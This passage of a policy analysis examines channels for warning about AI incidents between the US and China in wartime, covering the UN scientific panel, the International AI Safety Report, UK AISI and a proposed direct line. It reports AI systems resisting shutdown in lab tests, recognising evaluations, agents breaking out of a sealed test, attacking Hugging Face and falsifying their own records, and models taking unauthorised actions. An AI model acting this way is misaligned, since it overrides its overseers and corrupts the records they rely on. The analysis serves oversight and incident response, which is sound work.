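Despite that vote, the panel has two members listed under the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two under China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. Germany is the only other country with two. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity as UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government about their work for the panel.

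That status gives them some legal protection. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges, such experts are immune from arrest while on mission, and they may use codes and sealed bags to communicate with the organisation. But in 1987 Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who was writing a report for a UN human-rights body, from travelling to Geneva to present it. The International Court of Justice advised that the convention protected him even against his own government, but it did so in December 1989, more than two years after he should have spoken. An American or Chinese member whose government objected to the panel's work during a war could expect a similar ruling to come too late to help.

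Each belligerent could also find something to distrust in how the panel is funded and run. Its money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation. Its members elected two co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of Canada. Japan, the Philippines and Canada are all treaty allies of the United States, and the first two lie close to Taiwan. In a war, Beijing could make at least as good a case against the panel as Washington, which has worried that Beijing might steer it.

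### What forty scientists could agree on

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers loss of control, in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. The panel wrote that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. In laboratory tests, systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result may mean little.

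The chapter on agents adds two reasons why the danger might grow. People are giving these systems more freedom to act, and developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make the resulting systems harder to control. The panel did not estimate how likely a loss of control is or when it might come.

The caution has some value in wartime. Scientists from both the United States and China helped to write these statements, so neither government could easily dismiss them as enemy propaganda. At the launch, Ressa called the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She said the differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work.

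She also said that forty people from 37 countries do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as "the minimum we all agree on". The printed disclaimer sets a looser standard, a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. Technical warnings often begin as a disturbing result from a single laboratory, which under either standard would probably not be included until others had repeated it.

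Governments had no veto over the text. At the launch, a reporter compared the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio defended his panel's approach, saying that facts get distorted when they are mixed with political preferences. The panel makes no recommendations for the same reason. Reporters asked him and Ressa several times what governments should do, and both declined to say on the panel's behalf.

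The work was quick by the standards of international science. The members first met in March, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and wrote the text in about six weeks. Even so, their figures stop in May, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten days after publication. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*. The panel may publish short briefs on urgent subjects in the meantime. The subjects it has mentioned so far include child safety, the environment and how well governance tools work.

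The biggest obstacle in a war would be the panel's mandate. The founding resolution confines it to "the non-military domain", and its members excluded chemical and biological misuse wherever it touched on military matters. If a commercial model malfunctioned in a navy's supply system, the panel could not discuss the incident, though it could discuss the same fault in the same model at a shipping company. A careful reader in either navy would understand the relevance, but someone would first have to find the fault in civilian use and publish it.

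The report reached readers in China, where a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the members for achieving a high degree of scientific consensus in a very short time. The UN issued the executive summary in Chinese, but its page offers the full text only in English and French.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other international review is older and has closer ties to one government. Countries attending the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for a shared account of the science. The British government commissioned it and chose Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because a year was a long wait, two shorter updates came out between the full editions, one in October 2025 on what AI systems could do and one in November 2025 on safeguards.

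More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, its writers had full discretion over its content. Governments take part through an advisory panel, which the report describes as giving "technical feedback only". Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) each nominated one member. The report's support staff work in the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

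China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to support this one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings, so "backing" overstates what China did, but China was willing to be listed and the United States was not. The two governments split the same way in a UN vote within days.

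| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023; commissioned by the UK |
| Writers | 40 members with three-year terms | More than 100 experts |
| Leadership | Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio |
| Role of governments | Approve the members, not the text | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts |
| China, February 2026 | Voted for the members | Nominated an adviser |
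| United States, February 2026 | Voted against the members | Declined to support the report |

The Safety Report has a wider pool of writers and a chair who can settle disputes, so its team can probably publish faster than a panel of 40 seeking consensus, but it still falls behind events. The February edition judged that existing systems still lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test. OpenAI regained control of them, so the judgement may well have been right. But a Chinese official who had relied on the report to understand what American systems might do by accident would have been badly prepared for the breakout.

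Bengio's role in both projects makes them easier to coordinate, and officials who have read one report will recognise the vocabulary of the other. It also means that the reports are not independent. The UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including on deception and on the weakness of outside testing. A sceptical reader in Beijing or Washington could reasonably give their agreement less weight than agreement between two independent reports.

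In a war, the United States and China would probably distrust different reports. American officials already say that authoritarian governments might influence the UN panel. Chinese officials would notice that an institute of the British government, an American ally, runs the other report's secretariat. A finding that appeared in both reports would be harder for either side to dismiss, even though the reports share some authors.

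### Two Frenchmen go to Hanoi

Scientists have also carried messages between enemies in person. The best-known case came out of the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. Some regular participants met in Paris in June 1967, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam and had no diplomatic relations with it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and part-time State Department adviser, was among them.

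The group discussed whether a private approach to Hanoi might help start talks. Herbert Marcovich, a French microbiologist at the Pasteur Institute, was willing to go, and he brought in a friend, Raymond Aubrac. Aubrac was an engineer and a hero of the French Resistance who worked for the UN's food agency in Rome. More usefully, he knew Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, who had stayed at his house near Paris in 1946 while negotiating with France. Kissinger told the State Department, which did not object. American officials later code-named the channel "Pennsylvania".

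Marcovich and Aubrac arrived in Hanoi on 21 July. They briefly visited Ho, who was old and unwell. They then talked at length with the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. The two Frenchmen explained that Washington might stop the bombing if it could be sure that talks would follow and that the North would not use the pause to send more men and supplies south. Dong answered that the bombing had to stop without conditions, but added that the Americans did not need to announce the halt and that talks could start once the bombing had stopped. This was more flexible than Hanoi's public position, and it interested Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, who had come to doubt that the bombing was working.

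In August Kissinger flew to Paris with an official reply for them to take back. The United States was willing to stop the bombing on the understanding that this would lead promptly to productive discussions, and it would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. As a sign of good faith, American aircraft would keep away from the centre of Hanoi for ten days from 24 August.

In the days before that date, the air force struck targets that Washington had already approved but that bad weather had kept it from attacking. On 20 August American aircraft flew more attack sorties against the North than on any earlier day of the war, and the raids, including some on Hanoi, continued for several days. North Vietnam refused visas to Marcovich and Aubrac, saying Hanoi was too dangerous, so on 25 August they gave the American message to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in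 Paris.

Hanoi answered on 11 September. It treated the offer as an ultimatum because it had arrived just after an escalation and promised only a short pause around the capital. For another five weeks the two Frenchmen relayed messages between Kissinger and Bo, who would not meet Kissinger directly. President Johnson made almost the same offer publicly in a speech in San Antonio on 29 September. On 20 October Bo refused any further meetings with the intermediaries, and the channel closed.

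The best-known reason for the failure is the bombing on 20 August, which reflected poor coordination in Washington. The officials drafting the peace message and the officers choosing targets were working to separate timetables. The two sides also disagreed on substance. Hanoi wanted an unconditional halt, and the American "assumption" about supplies looked like a politely worded condition. North Vietnam's leaders were also already planning the major offensive they launched at Tet in January 1968, so they may not have wanted talks that autumn on any terms. Official negotiations opened in Paris in May 1968, after Johnson had cut back the bombing.

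Marcovich and Aubrac succeeded at the part that intermediaries can control. They reached the head of a hostile government within weeks, reported his words accurately enough for Washington to draft a reply, and kept the exchange private while it lasted. Their nationality mattered as much as their contacts, because an American professor could not have walked into Pham Van Dong's office that July. Aubrac did not regularly attend the scientific meetings, but Pugwash gave an adviser to the American government a place to meet Marcovich, who knew to ask him.

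### The dialogues on AI safety

AI researchers have built something similar. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They first met in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called on governments to set up national authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and to work on a joint plan for severe ones.

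These statements commit only the people who signed them. But they show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on quite specific limits, which would give a wartime negotiator a starting point. As far as is publicly known, neither government has used the participants to carry messages.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers of these meetings to invite participants from several countries even when the aim is to influence only the United States and China. In their guide, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, they argue that a mixed group makes people less likely to treat the discussion as a contest between two sides. Outsiders may also find it less objectionable than a meeting of only Americans and Chinese. They suggest a relatively neutral venue, and mention Singapore and Switzerland.

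In wartime the second of those reasons would probably matter more. Guest and his co-authors worry that colleagues might accuse participants of dealing with an adversary, or that officials might see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt at foreign policy. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for American citizens to negotiate without permission with a foreign government that is in a dispute with the United States. Nobody has ever been convicted under it, but a scientist who met Chinese colleagues during a war over Taiwan would have reason to think about it. Attending a meeting in Singapore with scientists from twenty countries would be easier to explain than meeting Chinese colleagues privately, and a Singaporean who talked to both sides would not have to justify it to the American authorities.

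In the IAPS guide, Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American ones, and they note that the same was true of the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. These ties make it harder to know whether a Chinese scientist is giving a personal view, but they would make a message sent through that scientist more likely to reach somebody in power. Messages might have more trouble reaching the American government, because a computer scientist would need the kind of introduction to the White House that Kissinger had to the State Department.

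Some of the guide's other advice would not suit wartime. It recommends avoiding discussion of military uses of AI, because national security tends to make people think about winning, but governments at war would most need to discuss those uses. The guide leaves organisers to decide how many participants should change between meetings, since newcomers widen the circle of contacts while repeated meetings can build particularly strong relationships. Those contacts or relationships would have to exist before a war began.

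### Which warnings scientists could carry

The panels and private messengers cannot handle incident notices. Neither panel has anyone on duty at night or access to the logs of a system that has just failed, and the UN panel may not discuss military systems at all. A private messenger would be quicker, but even with a welcome from Ho Chi Minh, Marcovich and Aubrac needed three days after landing in Hanoi to get their main conversation with the prime minister.

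Scientists could still improve the notices that others send. Before a war, American and Chinese researchers could agree on what a useful notice contains: the model involved, the access it had, whether copies might still be running, and what evidence would show that nobody had ordered its actions. OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records, so a method for protecting logs from the systems they cover would be worth publishing now. The UN panel wrote that incident reporting has to address attribution and who was in control of a system. A short technical brief on those questions would fall within the panel's mandate as long as the examples were civilian.

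Technical warnings suit publication better, although, as Guest and Williams pointed out, they may help readers build the dangerous thing. Researchers can often avoid part of this problem by publishing how to detect a fault but not how to produce it. For example, a test that shows whether a model hides its reasoning is useful to an enemy's safety engineers but not much use to its weapons designers. The panels would then help separate solid warnings from the many weak ones. But the UN panel's job is to assess existing research, so it cannot publish a warning that a laboratory or government has decided to keep secret.

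Safety know-how would be the easiest thing for the two countries to share. A war could stop new exchanges, but people would keep the published papers already on their computers. If engineers in both countries had learned to test models in roughly the same way, they would keep recognising the same failures for a while even without contact. The effect would fade as the models changed, probably within a year or two at the present speed.

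A panel that strictly separates science from policy is poorly suited to proposing mutual limits. The UN panel may not make recommendations, and the Global Dialogue, which may, includes every government. A belligerent that wanted to test an idea quietly would do better with a trusted individual. IAPS describes one modest way scientists can still help. If participants publish a summary after a dialogue, each side learns that the other side's experts are also worried, and neither can hold back on safety in the belief that the other does not care. Guterres sought a similar effect among governments when he said at the launch of the UN report, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

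Although the 40 members of the UN panel know one another, and two live in the United States and two in China, a member who carried a message for Washington or Beijing, as Aubrac once did for Washington, would strain the promise not to take instructions from governments. It would also give Lovelace's earlier complaint some substance. Former members would be freer, but the first terms don't end until February 2029. Until then, the better candidates are probably the scientists who attend the unofficial dialogues and hold no UN post.

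## The case for the UK and the network of AI safety institutes

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report depend on what companies and researchers choose to publish, but a few governments can examine the models directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what many new American models can do before their release. If one of those models later caused damage in China during a war, British officials could explain how it behaves, which neither a diplomat nor the UN panel could do.

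In December 2026, AISI described a simulated company network that it had spent five months building for AI models to break into, the hardest test of this kind it had designed. A model got through the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, invented and ran their own security experiments, which AISI had not seen before. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI cautioned against making too much of the result, partly because no human team was defending the network and a configuration error had given the models an easier start than intended.

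That kind of knowledge would help if an American agent escaped its test environment and cut power to part of a Chinese port. Engineers there would want to know whether the model had gone beyond its instructions before, and AISI might already have the answer. It has published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" involving Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An account like that, published before the blackout, would be better evidence of an accident than anything Washington wrote afterwards.

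AISI would know the model, but it would not know the details of the incident, because only the people running the agent would have its logs, its instructions and a list of the machines it had reached. Its published tests also concern commercial models, and a version that the US armed forces had adapted might behave differently. AISI could therefore explain an incident notice, but somebody else would have to write it.

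### Ten institutes and a shared method

AISI works with similar bodies abroad through the Network. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. NIST, the American standards agency, credits its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, with founding the Network.

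For the network's launch, American, British and Singaporean staff ran common tests on Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later joint exercises covered several languages and then AI agents.

Much of the Network's work since then has gone into making tests comparable. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the group's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The US had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

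The members published their points of agreement in February 2026, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the main ones. Testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should state how uncertain the results are and write the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. They should also check whether a model's safeguards work in other languages. A Chinese official who received a British warning that followed these rules could give it to an engineer, who would know how to check it.

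The members did not settle how much testers should reveal. When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, a paper from Canada's institute proposed "selective disclosure", in which testers would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data about weapons or hacking and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this paper and one from Singapore's institute on how to test a whole AI system, including everything built around the model. Singapore's approach is closer to the conditions of a real incident, where a model usually has tools, passwords and a task.

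In Seoul, the Network also completed its first guidance document, which advises outside testers on choosing tests, keeping useful logs and getting the best performance from a model. The members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

The Network's members exchange methods, software and opinions about good practice. They have not announced any obligation to share unreleased models or confidential results, or to warn one another about incidents. Although Australia and the United States both belonged to the Network in 2026, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to a public inbox. The Network could add an emergency contact list fairly easily, but the list would not include China.

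Washington also has its own purposes for the group. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials would almost certainly take that as a reference to China.

### China's counterparts

The founders left China out of the Network, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes. In February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), calling it China's version of an AI safety institute.

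Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews to find out what the institute, CnAISDA, does. They concluded that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and that it does not seem set up to test models itself. Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

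Some of CnAISDA's member organisations do test models. Singer and colleagues name the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their tests cover risks ranging from damage to China's national image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and the quality of the work is sometimes hard to judge from outside. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, also appears to evaluate Chinese models. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) had already identified most of CnAISDA's members as government-linked bodies doing work similar to that of the American and British institutes.

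A British institute with a warning to pass on would therefore have several possible recipients, none with a clear duty to act on it. CnAISDA's advantage is the people around it, including Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who does not appear on its website but seems closely connected to it. Either could probably reach a senior official. But an urgent notice sent to CnAISDA at night would go to a university office, where there might be nobody to receive it.

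One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a body under the industry ministry that also provides testing services to the military industry. The United States would hardly want an ally to send the center details of how American models fail.

CnAISDA has had some contact with people from Network countries. In July 2026 it held a closed workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The more than 70 participants included conference delegates from the UK, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The organisers did not say whether any of the delegates worked for a safety institute. AISI now has at least one specialist on these Chinese bodies.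 Guest, who co-wrote both studies of them, has since joined the institute, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by his former colleagues Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh.

### Why the UK

Britain has the strongest technical claim among the Network's members to act as an intermediary. The United States is also a member, but it would be a belligerent. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, describes Britain's AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models from American companies. Testers in several countries use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

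AISI has also measured the hacking skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to its website, these skills were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI therefore knows something about the technology on both sides, and it did not need Beijing's permission to test the Chinese models because anyone can download them.

The British government also wants to be an intermediary of sorts. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up global principles for frontier AI, though he was talking about peacetime rules (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, use the same phrase for AISI's possible role in highly technical matters,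 arguing that the institute is well placed because it has talented staff and belongs to neither AI superpower.

Britain and China already have an official dialogue on AI. It took place in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, the British Foreign Office's director for international science and technology, chaired the meeting. Officials from China's internet regulator, three other Chinese government bodies and the British technology ministry, which includes AISI, also attended.

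The outcome was modest. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the two sides supported further exchanges and agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, help developing countries and carry out the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The account does not mention AI incidents or model testing.

The chairs may matter more than the text, because Sun is also the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. British officials have therefore already met the person who would probably handle a note about an AI failure. The technology ministry's head of international AI policy, Amit Thapar, met Chinese AI experts the same month, according to China Daily (2025). In June 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told her Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Britain was willing to expand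 cooperation on AI and that its policy on Taiwan would not change, according to ECNS's *China, UK pledge deeper cooperation at strategic dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Those assurances would be hard to keep in a war over Taiwan in which Britain supported the American side.

### Access with Washington's consent

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. It relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could obstruct that cooperation.

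In June, days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using the model and a consumer version, Fable 5. American officials said they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness minor but suspended both models worldwide. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, the government had never before used an export-control directive against an AI company.

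It is unclear whether AISI lost access in June. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office was lobbying for a British exemption, which suggests that Britain did not have one. Yet IT Pro described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release. If so, AISI had finished its early tests of Mythos 5 when the order came. The order could still have kept AISI from going back to the model, as it would need to do after an incident.

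Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 but withheld it from AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access, and gave the institute no explanation. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

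The White House reversed its request after 17 days, following lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

All this happened between close allies in peacetime. In a war, Washington would have stronger reasons to control what American companies show foreigners, and even a short gap in testing would matter. An institute that last tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed the simulated break-in, would badly mislead anyone who asked what GPT-6 Astra might do.

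### What Britain could lawfully pass on

British law would not rule out a message to Beijing. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for officials to make damaging disclosures without lawful authority about certain subjects, including defence and confidential information from other governments. But officials have that authority when disclosure is part of their duties, so ministers could approve the message.

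Company secrets raise a separate problem. AISI sees unreleased models because developers trust it to keep much of what it finds confidential. If the institute passed a developer's secrets to China, the developer could sue for breach of confidence. English courts allow disclosure when the public interest clearly outweighs the duty of confidence, and a warning that might prevent a retaliatory strike would be a strong case. But nobody would want to test that argument in court during a war, and the company could stop cooperating with AISI.

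Intelligence is more restricted. Britain and the United States share it on the understanding that neither will pass the other's material to a third country without permission. If AISI learned of a flaw from American intelligence, it would need American permission to mention it. Export controls may also apply, because American rules still apply to controlled technology abroad and Britain restricts technology that China could put to military use.

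Most of these obstacles would disappear if Washington wanted the message sent. It could release the relevant intelligence, license the technical details, and press the company to agree. AISI could then explain an American notice to Chinese engineers with everyone's approval.

The harder case is when Britain knows something that Washington would rather keep from Beijing. Suppose AISI found that a model widely used by American contractors tended to attack networks it had not been ordered to enter. Warning China would help it defend itself against accidental attacks, but would also reveal a weakness in American systems. If Britain sent the warning, it would probably lose access to the next model, whatever a court might decide.

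The institute would have more freedom with Chinese models. It owes no duty of confidence to the maker of a model it has downloaded from the internet, so it could tell Beijing about a fault it found in one. Washington might still object to an ally helping the enemy repair its AI.

### How Beijing might see the institute

China would have reasons to treat AISI as part of Britain's security apparatus. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they said it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of the network in the December 2026 test.

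Beijing had quarrelled with the same centre a month earlier, after British cyber officials said China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that such claims would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). She said governments should write new rules for these risks through the UN. If a speech about hacking could cause that reaction in peacetime, Beijing would be very suspicious of a British message in wartime.

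AISI's best answer to doubts about its independence from Washington is its record of publishing results that embarrass American companies. It reported that OpenAI's models could break into a well-defended network and that Anthropic's model had taken actions nobody had authorised. Chinese readers have less reason to doubt these findings than a British statement that an American attack was an accident, because that statement would suit Washington. A technical explanation of the attack would be most convincing if it also included something Washington disliked.

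Singapore would face less of this suspicion because it is not an American treaty ally. Its institute has tested models jointly with Britain's but, unlike AISI, is not known to receive unreleased American models regularly. If Washington and the company agreed, Britain could give Singapore's staff the technical explanation to present.

### Publishing instead of passing messages

AISI could avoid many of the legal and trust problems by publishing its findings. American and British export controls generally do not cover information that is already public, and Chinese engineers could check a published test for themselves. At the Shanghai workshop in July 2026, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, one of the scientists behind the international dialogues, called for open methods and reproducible evaluations. The Network had adopted similar principles in San Diego.

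AISI might publish a test for whether an agent alters its own logs, and instructions for running it in Inspect. It could also report a general finding, such as that several leading models had begun copying themselves to other machines, without naming a company or describing a particular weakness. The institute could do this even if Washington cut off its supply of new models, because it could develop the tests on models that anyone can download.

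Washington might object even to a general finding. Anyone who read AISI's December report, including Chinese military planners, could learn that a GPT-6.2 Astra run typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 to break into the simulated network. In wartime the United States would probably ask Britain to delay or omit such figures, and Britain would probably agree. The methods would be easier to release than the scores and would stay useful for longer, although testers would have to revise them as the models improved.

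Publication would be too slow for an urgent notice about a particular failure, but it could help beforehand if AISI took up Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal to work on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. An American notice could then include a trace in a format that Chinese engineers already knew how to read. A British engineer and a Chinese one would also need each other's telephone numbers and permission from both governments to use them. The UK–China dialogue would be an obvious place to arrange that before a war.

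## The case for a direct US–China line instead

Supporters of a direct line want the US and Chinese governments to arrange for their engineers to call each other without a British institute in between. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, of the think tank IAPS, argue for a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because having few parties "reduces coordination costs and competing political agendas".

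The candidate intermediaries have agendas. Four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the State Department announced that nine partners, including the UK and Singapore, had signed an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. A Chinese official might well prefer to hear about an American AI failure from the Americans rather than from one of their partners.

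With a direct line, a country can also disclose the failure only to the country that needs to know, without informing an intermediary government.

The strongest argument for a direct line is that the side receiving a notice could get quick answers to its questions. Engineers in a blacked-out Chinese port who wanted to know which passwords an American agent had obtained might wait a day or more for an answer by the Swiss route. On a direct line with technical staff at both ends, they could get the answer in the same conversation. They could also ask follow-up questions, which matters more because people dealing with a failure rarely know at the start what they need to find out.

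### A line for civilians

Washington and Beijing already have a hotline between their leaders, which they agreed to set up in 1998, and a Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries, which dates from 2008. Elmgren and Koh consider neither suitable for AI. The people who answer lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, the procedures are too slow, and the two governments have no shared definitions. Beijing has also left both lines unused for political reasons.

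IAPS therefore proposes a separate channel run by civilian agencies, since military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a dispute. The State Department would lead on the American side. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which already examines models from the main American laboratories before release, would provide technical support. The Chinese foreign ministry would be the State Department's counterpart and would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which oversees safety assessments of Chinese models and has close ties to the leadership. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the regulator lead, so that a notice would reach technical staff without passing through diplomats.

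The State Department has relevant experience because it runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up these offices, which operate around the clock and exchange standard messages about events such as missile launches. In 2013 they agreed to use the same link for warnings about cyber incidents that one side might mistake for an attack by the other. Elmgren and Koh suggest that an American AI centre could copy the management structure too, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

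They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The channel would carry factual, technical information in three tiers, with rules on when to use each tier and how it would work. For the tiers, they draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which separates sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They prefer "notification" to "reporting" because neither government would be obliged to send anything.

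A voluntary channel should be easier to agree on. Elmgren and Koh expect Washington to worry that China would demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They argue that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it about equally, and they see signs that both are coming to believe this. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of frontier AI, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

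The channel would be for malfunctions, theft and misuse by groups outside government. The two governments would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state, and neither would use this one to argue about blame. These limits are sensible in peacetime, but in a war the port blackout would look like a hostile act until someone showed otherwise, so the officials on duty would have to decide whether they could use the line at all. The rules would need to say explicitly that a government may always use it to report a failure of its own AI, whatever else the two countries are doing to each other.

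### The naval model

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren later proposed turning the idea into a standing forum, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They think Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them.

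The forum would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set the procedure for notices, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren's proposal would cover military systems as well as civilian ones, and would adapt the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

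Including joint incident reviews and industry would fix weaknesses in a direct line. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, companies held most of the evidence and took weeks to establish what had happened. If American and Chinese specialists had already reviewed a few small incidents together, they would know what the other side's logs looked like and whom to ask about them. That knowledge might still be useful in the first weeks of a war.

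The choice of the maritime agreement as a model is less reassuring. China missed a scheduled meeting under the agreement in December 2020 and cancelled the meetings in August 2022. They did not resume until April 2024.

### Three summits

The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became a more prominent subject each time. When Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold official talks on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would soon begin discussing a protocol to keep powerful models away from groups outside government.

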